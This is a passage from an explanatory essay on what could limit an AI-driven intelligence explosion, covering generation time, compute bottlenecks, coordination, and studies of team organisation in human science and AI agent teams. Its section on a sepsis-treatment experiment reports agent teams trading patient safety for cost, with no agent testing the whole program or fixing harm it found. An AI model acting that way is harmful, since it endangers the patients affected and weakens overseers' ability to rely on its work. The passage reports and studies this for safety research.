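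Nobody knows how many AI agents can work on the same research problem before extra agents stop helping. Trammell says this question has barely been studied, and proposes testing it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period.

### Generation time

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to finish one AI system before they can use it to build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". He shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity in a finite time, a mathematical singularity.

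Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the example, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take only 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

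If the generations do not get shorter fast enough, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. For example, generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. It passes four years at the 31st generation and six years at the 227th. Only finitely many generations then fit into any given period, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, even if each system is a trillion times better than the last.

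Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers could shorten the generation time almost to zero. The table shows computing speed in Solomonoff's example, as a multiple of its starting value, if the minimum generation time were three or six months.

| Years from the start | No minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 16 |
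| 5 | – | 512 | 64 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 256 |

With either minimum, progress accelerates at first and then settles into steady exponential growth. Ord expects something similar in reality. Progress would speed up as AI systems replaced people, continue at a fast but steady rate once machines did everything, and slow down as the systems approached some upper limit.

This result still allows for an intelligence explosion, which requires a period of acceleration but not infinite growth. The acceleration could still be enormous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year. A minimum generation time affects how fast an explosion goes and how soon the acceleration ends more than it affects whether one starts.

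### What sets the generation time

Ord lists feedback loops of very different lengths. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon, because they leave the underlying model unchanged.

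For a new model, the generation time includes research, training, testing and approval. Chan and colleagues mention two possible ways around long training runs. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and they can make training more efficient, so that a model reaches a given level sooner. Nobody knows how far either method can go.

Amdahl's law applies to the whole sequence. Suppose a company spends ten months on each generation: five on research, three on training, one on tests and one waiting for approval. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster, a generation still takes just over five months, so the company only about doubles its speed. Approval's share of the total rises from a tenth to a fifth, so cutting it from a month to a week now saves about 15% of the total instead of about 8%.

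Companies and governments decide how long approval takes. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside experts to test AI systems before companies use them internally. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a rule under which a company can do research only with the model it had a certain number of months earlier. Such a rule holds research back more as progress speeds up. If models' usefulness for research doubles every six months, a three-month delay leaves the company with a model about 70% as useful as its newest one. If it doubles every month, the delayed model is only an eighth as useful.

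Organisation directly affects timing, and its effect grows as the technical steps get shorter. Deliberate pauses are an extreme case. But a delay at one company has a limited effect because its rivals can continue, unless a common rule slows them all.

### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute

AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips. If a company suddenly had a million times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, the extra researchers might design much better experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for results. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, three things determine how much AI can speed up a field: the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of research tasks that AI does, and how productive AI is at them.

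Economists describe the strength of this bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, compute and research labour are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits total output. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

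The table gives the increase in total research effort if labour grows a millionfold while compute stays the same, using the standard formula with equal weight on both inputs.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 250,000-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under twofold |
| 0 | None |

In Whitfill and Wu's model (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025), software alone can produce an explosion if σ is above 1 and new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

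They estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have used far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much of it per employee.

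Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, replacing the amount of compute a company had for research with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of its largest models. They got almost the opposite answer, with σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

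### Why near-frontier experiments matter

The same data can support both answers. For example, a company might have 300 units of compute for research and need 100 to train its largest model, so it can run three full-size experiments. A few years later it has 3,000 units, but its largest model now takes 1,000. It has ten times as much compute for research and can still run only three full-size experiments. More efficient algorithms do not help, because they equally reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest model, and developers then train a more capable model.

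Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the company could run 3,000 tests instead of three. Researchers already use very small models to predict some things about large ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions, and AI researchers could do that research.

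But some methods give big gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a large advantage over older designs in big training runs but a fairly small one in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. They also consider an extreme case in which an improved algorithm helps only if the company has enough compute to use it. If training compute stopped growing, even perfect algorithms would eventually bring no further gains.

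Two AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave some support to the idea that testing is the harder part. They said that AI could easily produce many ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad would be difficult. That might require experiments, or better judgement, which would reduce the number of experiments needed.

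The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff figures included people who did no research. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong proportion would not change the estimates of σ if the true proportion stayed the same from year to year, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong.

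Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, it also suggests using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

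### How fast computing capacity is growing

If researchers cannot make up for a lack of compute, progress depends on the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

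The largest single sites have grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to about 300,000 in June 2025. Better chips account for part of the overall growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

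The supply of new chips would take about nine months to double. That is very fast compared with most industries but slow for an intelligence explosion, in which a software improvement could double the number of AI researchers overnight.

More research compute may not bring many more near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued while the compute available for research grew only 2.5-fold a year, the number of full-size experiments companies could run would fall by at least a third each year. They could avoid this by letting their largest models grow more slowly. A company also has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments, and the balance can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute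 used for running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Which limit is likely to matter most

The need to do some steps in order is the best established of these limits. It follows from the way companies train models, and adding more AI researchers cannot remove it. But it still allows a great deal of acceleration. A company that spent three months on each new model could complete four generations in a year and improve each one further between training runs.

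Of these limits, scarce compute is the most likely to prevent an explosion through software alone. The estimate based on near-frontier experiments implies that millions of AI researchers would add little until more chips arrived, while the estimate based on total research compute implies that they would add a great deal. Neither is reliable enough to depend on heavily. Even if compute is the main obstacle, it may only delay an explosion, since AI could also speed up chip design and production. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough.

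The evidence is weakest for the limit set by coordination. That limit could be so high that AI researchers never reach it, or so low that most of a workforce of one million would be wasted. It is also the limit that AI researchers could most easily raise by themselves, because better coordination software doesn't require new factories.

These limits also affect one another. If a company has too few chips to run many AI researchers, it will not reach the ceiling on how many can work together. But scarce compute makes other kinds of organisation more valuable, such as avoiding duplicate experiments. A company with plenty of chips loses little by repeating an experiment, but one with enough compute for only three near-frontier experiments wastes a third of them if it repeats one. Duplication between companies also wastes compute. If four companies secretly run the same failed experiment, the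 industry uses four times as much compute as it needed to learn the same thing.

Scarce compute therefore does not support the strong claim, even though it makes the number of researchers less important. It does give the owners of chips more control over research. If anyone can copy an AI researcher but few have enough compute to test its ideas, the companies and governments with the most compute will decide which ideas get tested.

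## Studies of how human science is organised

The growth models show what would happen if better organisation raised a constant such as δ or λ, but not by how much it does in practice. The only long record of such effects comes from human science, which sociologists and economists have studied for about a century. Some of their findings concern the rate of discovery (how fast useful results come) and others its direction (which results people find). Either could affect the date of an intelligence explosion, since a field can progress slowly because it finds little or because it looks in the wrong place.

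### Discoveries that several people made

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with a rival design. (Roughly) Daily (2025), introducing an essay by Brian Potter, describes many heroic inventors as the winners of close races. Without Bell, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time. Cases like this are the best historical support for the strong claim.

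In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Kevin Kelly writes in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five people with a claim to the steamboat and at least six with a claim to the electric railway. Given railways and electric motors, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, and do not depend on any single inventor.

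The sociologist Robert Merton stated the preconditions more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Knowledge and tools are technical capability, but attention depends partly on organisation, because researchers tend to work on what someone will fund, publish or reward. Merton's version therefore supports the strong claim less than the bare list does.

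The list also has a selection problem. It leaves out inventions that were possible in, say, 1850 but that nobody thought of, and discoveries that only one person made. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies in which almost all had two or more independent inventors, and adds that the exceptions often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment. But those surveys also cover only technologies that succeeded.

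### How often a discovery has a backup

A better method is to count the duplicate discoveries in a whole body of research. Studies that do this, collected in Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, found far fewer duplicates than the famous examples suggest. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the typical project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

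Structural biology provides firmer evidence. Its researchers work out the shapes of proteins and usually deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so the records show when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened with 2.9% of proteins. Disputes over who had invented something first affected at most 0.02% of American patent applications.

Clancy then asked what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If the chance of someone else publishing the idea were 2–3% a year, the idea would more likely than not still be unpublished after twenty years. The table extends the calculation to higher annual chances.

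| Chance each year that someone else makes the discovery | Still missing after 5 years | Still missing after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | About one in a million | 2 years |

Important discoveries probably belong in the lower rows. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group, and scientists chose proteins partly by how much attention the results were likely to get. Clancy concludes that if the original discoverers of central scientific ideas had not found them, plenty of others would have, but that this is not true of more peripheral ideas. The ideas most dependent on their discoverers are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

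Ideas can go unshared for decades. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and each side developed subjects that the other neglected. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

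Many companies can see the importance of automating AI research, so achieving it is unlikely to depend on any one of them. A method that would make it possible might be less certain to be discovered if most researchers thought it unpromising. Multiple discovery is better evidence about whether an advance will happen than about when. If the first team failed to make a discovery, and the chance of another team making it was 10% each year, it would arrive ten years late on average.

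### The research effort behind Moore's law

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued as companies and managers changed, but it took far more research effort to sustain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that it required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure measures total effort rather than the number of people with a particular job title.

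In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note on an earlier version of the paper, an economist objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first did, so the need for more people is hardly surprising. This is a fair point about what to call the trend, but it does not change how many researchers the trend required. A later study, mentioned on the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found rising costs.

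Over forty years, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. In the standard growth equation, that gives an r of nearly 5, well above the estimates for software. A field could therefore pass the threshold for accelerating progress even as its ideas became much harder to find in Bloom and colleagues' sense, if machines could do all the research and put the gains straight back into it. The equation leaves out the factories and physical experiments that chip research also depends on.

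By the same equation, if λ is 1, density would have increased about 700-fold in forty years instead of a millionfold had the number of researchers never risen. The steady growth depended on companies and governments deciding, year after year, to spend more. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers also published joint roadmaps of which advances the industry would need and when. Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that organisation makes no difference to timing.

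### Team size and the kind of work teams produce

Moore's law shows the effect of adding researchers, but not of grouping them differently. The best-known study of grouping is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a preprint covering more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. *Nature* published a revised version in 2019, which covered 65 million according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). James Evans later co-wrote the essay that credits groups, rather than single minds, with past leaps in intelligence.

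Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one. They used a "disruption index", which depends on how later papers cite a given paper:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 later papers cite the paper alone, 20 cite it with its sources and 20 cite only the sources, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper replaced what came before it, while a negative score suggests that people still need the older work.

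Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Authors working alone were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, and small teams on older, less popular work. Because people who work alone may differ from those who join large teams, the researchers also compared papers by the same author, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. The pattern did not hold in some fields, including computing and engineering. Researchers in these fields often publish at conferences, and the data covered only journals.

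Critics soon questioned the disruption index. Papers have cited more sources over time, which lowers their scores, and teams have also grown. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) corrected for this in 7.8 million articles and found an effect of team size too small to matter for policy. Disruption rose slightly with team size when the analysis used the scores themselves instead of percentile ranks.

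Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, investigated why careful researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions about whether larger teams produce less disruptive work. They analysed about 108,000 papers, mostly in biology and medicine, in 320 ways, each a reasonable combination of choices about the disruption index, the time allowed for citations and the factors to hold constant. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of the analyses and significantly more disruptive in 38. Small teams were more disruptive in 58 of the 60 analyses that Leibel and Bornmann considered best justified.

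However, the effect was tiny. On average, moving from a team of two to a team of seven lowered the score by about 5% of a standard deviation. Differences between individual authors mattered more than team size, with a gap of about 30% of a standard deviation between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption.

### The 2026 dispute over disruption

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers and concluded that the small-team advantage came from the disruption index itself. Larger teams usually cite more sources, which gives later writers more chances to cite a team's paper together with one of its sources. Each time they do, the paper's score falls. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted sources until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored higher.

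They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. Its average value rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested it using papers that had won recognition such as Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award in computer science. The new index ranked a randomly chosen recognised paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 94% of the time in each collection. The old index did so between 26% and 79% of the time.

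Lin, Yang and Wu replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Lingfei Wu had co-written the original study. Their main example is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms at extremely low temperatures. Another team had just produced it in rubidium atoms, and the paper reported a much larger condensate in sodium. This extended an existing discovery, and the old index gives the paper −0.55, but the new one gives it +0.61, as if it had replaced the earlier work.

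Most papers cite many rarely cited sources, which pull the average up because a source with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a paper, and one of its sources has only 400 citations. Even if all 400 of the papers citing that source also cite the paper, the other 600 cite the paper without the source, so the score for the pair is (600 − 400)/1,000, or +0.2.

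A famous paper will therefore tend to score well on the new index whatever kind of contribution it made. This helps to explain why the index identifies prizewinners so well, and perhaps why large teams, whose papers attract more citations on average, score higher on it. The reply does not settle the matter either, because Lin and colleagues find no consistent link between the old index and the number of sources, whereas Huang and Xie find that the index falls steeply as the number of sources rises to about 30. Until someone explains that difference, Leibel and Bornmann's very small effect is the safest estimate.

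These studies compare individual papers, so none of them measures the rate of discovery. A paper with ten authors uses more people than a paper with one, so to learn which arrangement achieves more, researchers would have to compare what ten people produce together with what the same ten produce separately.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of eight can work very differently if one has a single leader and the other has six. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) measured this difference as the share of a paper's authors who led the research, for example by designing it or writing the paper. They took the roles from 89,575 papers that listed each author's contributions, then trained a program to guess the roles in another 16.4 million.

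Xu and colleagues found that flatter teams, in which more members led, produced more novel combinations of ideas and more disruptive papers. Hierarchical teams got more citations in the first ten years but fewer after twenty. They also made their leaders more productive and their supporting members less so. The effects held when the same person moved between teams of the same size. This suggests that a laboratory could improve its research by sharing out leadership, without hiring anyone. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the cause remains unclear. Scientists may share leadership because a project is already unusual, rather than the shared leadership making it so.

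The result also depends on who counts as a leader. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, point to a 2024 study that counted only the people who conceived and designed the research as leaders, and found that flatter teams were less disruptive. Teams may benefit from sharing responsibility for supervising and writing, but not from having everyone design the experiment.

A study of 150,817 papers compares 15 countries. In 45% of papers from China, fewer than half the authors had leading roles, compared with 20% of papers from the United States, and team size did not fully explain the gap. The main public funders of basic science in China, Japan and South Korea supported an unusually large share of hierarchical teams. National habits and funding rules can give many laboratories the same faults, in which case rival laboratories cannot make up for one another's faults.

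Evidence from computer science is thinner. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) used researchers' career length as a stand-in for their power, and found a curved relationship between hierarchy and citations in computer science and three of the four other fields it covered. There may be no single best amount of hierarchy. Even if flat teams produce more original work, this mainly affects the direction of research.

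### Funding that allows for failure

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding American biomedical research to study how funders affect what scientists attempt. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supported scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was fairly forgiving at the first review. Typical grants from the government's National Institutes of Health lasted about three years and paid for a particular project that the scientist had described in advance.

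The study compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, after weighting the groups to make their records similar. HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and they moved into new topics more often. These results are consistent with longer funding encouraging people to take risks, and they suggest that it affects both the rate and direction of research.

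The funders did not choose scientists at random, so HHMI may have spotted promise that a publication record does not reveal. Its scientists also received more money, and the prestige may have brought them better students. The effect of patience alone could be much smaller than 96%.

### Access to other people's results

Stronger evidence on timing comes from events that suddenly gave researchers access to one another's work or took it away. In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. Many came from Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues compared later citations to these patents with citations to similar patents from other owners.

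Other companies cited the Bell patents about 17% more than expected over the next five years, and young, small companies accounted for most of the increase. The information was already public in the patents, but more companies could now afford to use it. The extra citations don't necessarily mean more invention in total, since some inventors may have switched to Bell's technology from something else. Bell also owned only about 1% of American patents in force, so the direct effect on national progress would have been modest.

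The First World War split scientists into two camps that could barely communicate, and journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from abroad with those in fields that had relied on research at home. Those who had relied on foreign research went on to publish fewer papers in top journals and produce less work that earned Nobel nominations. Losing access to that research therefore slowed discovery. The war also disrupted science in many other ways, but the comparison removes those that affected both groups equally.

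The direction of research changed as well. Clancy describes how the titles of papers from the two camps grew less alike each year until the war ended, and did not fully converge afterwards. The camps began to work on different things. If discoveries followed a fixed order, they should have kept finding the same things separately.

### How far the results carry over to AI research

Most of these samples contain little of the work that matters to an intelligence explosion. Much of computer science is published outside journals, and AI companies keep many of their most valuable results private. The research on team size is especially hard to apply. Near-frontier experiments need a lot of compute, and the companies that can pay for it tend to have large teams. Comparing large and small AI teams would therefore partly be a comparison of rich and poor groups.

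Scarce compute also changes how useful it is to give researchers time to try ideas that may fail. A biologist with five years of secure funding can try an odd idea using some time and materials, whereas an odd idea at an AI company may use up one of very few near-frontier experiments. Tolerating failure might still be worthwhile, but mainly for ideas that researchers can first test at small scale.

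Access matters less when results spread quickly. At the recent pace of improvement in algorithms, a laboratory that learns of every advance a year late needs about three times as much compute as the leader, while one that learns a month late needs only about 10% more. Published papers, departing employees and freely available models keep many delays short, but they could become much longer if there were a war or if laboratories generally became secretive.

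Even the larger effects would probably move the date of an explosion by years, not decades. If every researcher in the worked example from the growth models became 39% more productive, as the HHMI scientists appeared to, the singular point would come after about seven years instead of ten. A whole field is unlikely to improve as much as a few dozen outstanding scientists did, so the actual change would probably be smaller. None of the studies covers research near the point where a feedback loop either accelerates or dies away, so they are evidence about when an explosion might happen, not whether it would.

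These are also studies of people, so their findings may not all apply to AI agents. AI agents have no careers to protect, so they need not be cautious for fear of losing a grant. Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work far more often than the 2–3% typical of human scientists. As AI systems take over the research, funding and hierarchy could therefore have less effect and duplication more.

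The Bell settlement is most relevant to AI for what it shows about market control. Making Bell's patents free to use increased invention in many industries, but Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telephone equipment, where Bell still dominated the market. Publishing AI methods might have a similarly limited effect if a few companies own most of the chips.

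## Experiments on teams of people and of AI agents

Scientists choose whom to work with, so their published papers can't show how they would have done in a different kind of team. Experiments come closer to showing this, because psychologists can give many groups the same tasks, and AI researchers can run copies of one model and change only how the copies work together.

### Whether a group has an ability of its own

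People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether the same is true of groups. They had 699 people, in groups of two to five, solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of their two studies, a single general factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores.

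This general ability was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. If that is right, a manager could get better work from the same people by changing how they talk to each other.

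Later studies disagree about this. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, tested 312 people and found that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that taking equal turns had no effect. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), who included some of the original researchers, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*. They found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

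The groups in the original study also worked together for hours rather than years, and none of them had to discover anything. At most, these experiments suggest that better teamwork might speed up research.

### One agent against four kinds of team

With AI agents, researchers can hold the ability of each worker constant. Yubin Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

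- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent divides up the task, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents all discuss the task with each other over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, who can also talk among themselves to a limited extent.

The experiments tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computation, so each member of a team could use less computation than an agent working alone. The table shows the average success rate on three of the six sets.

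| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

The financial tasks divide easily. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, consist of a few steps that an agent must do in order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

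Across all six sets, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents on average. Teams helped less when one agent was already good at the task, which was the best-supported statistical result. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to make the results worse. Better models could therefore remove the need for a team on any particular task, though a company would probably then give the models harder tasks.

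Adding more agents to a team soon caused problems. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Google models, and the weaker model did best with seven. They estimate that doubling the size of a team roughly triples the total number of turns its agents take. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in teams that build applications. The amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, as Brooks's law would suggest. However, that experiment measured how much text the agents processed, which can rise even when the work gets done sooner.

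These limits do not rule out a company using thousands of agents. With a fixed budget, a tenth agent takes resources from the other nine, but a company that buys more chips can add agents without doing so. The models tested are also old by now. When Kim and colleagues tried newer ones on web-browsing tasks, their formula predicted the teams' success rates to within about six percentage points on average, so the pattern seems to have held at least up to those models.

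The experiments also included 13 teams that mixed different models. Mixed teams with a lead agent did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams without a leader did 2 points better. These results give little support to the hope that variety will make AI researchers more productive, but the test is weak because the models differed in ability as well as in approach.

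In the planning experiment, the same models, with the same tools and budget, succeeded between 17% and 57% of the time depending on how they were organised. This is strong evidence against the view that the arrangement of workers makes no difference. But each arrangement was a piece of software that a rival could copy, so the result is compatible with the weak claim.

### Problems that no agent takes responsibility for

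Teams can also make different choices than a single agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

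The program could not do both. The test included 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Even if the program treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. It was 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

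More capable models did not always do worse in teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how a team behaved on another task.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Each programmer worked on its own part, and the teams were less likely to test the whole program or fix harm when they found it. Differences in whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. This is a correlation, and the AI model that read the agents' records knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgement. On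 the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole program who could change any part of it. A similar combination worked best when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals.

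This experiment measured safety, not speed, so it is mostly relevant to control. If a company hands its research to teams of agents, it cannot learn from tests of the individual models whether any agent in a team is looking out for harm. Responsibility could also affect timing, because a research team might complete every part of a project without anyone checking whether the combined results answer the question. The experiment did not test this.

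### Debate inside a single model

In their essay on social intelligence, Evans and colleagues relied partly on the idea that a single model reasons by holding a kind of internal debate. Two of them helped to test this idea in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Junsol Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two such models and to ordinary models built on the same foundations. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions and changed perspective much more often, even when they wrote no more working than the ordinary models.

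To test whether debate improves the answers or is only correlated with better ones, the researchers altered one "feature" in a small reasoning model. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that tends to appear in particular contexts. This one appears with words such as "Oh!", when a speaker expresses surprise in a conversation. The model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

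This striking result may not be due to debate. A randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than a randomly chosen non-conversational feature, so most of the improvement came from something particular to the surprise feature. When that feature was stronger, the model also checked its working against the target about six more times per puzzle, and more careful checking also helps an individual working alone.

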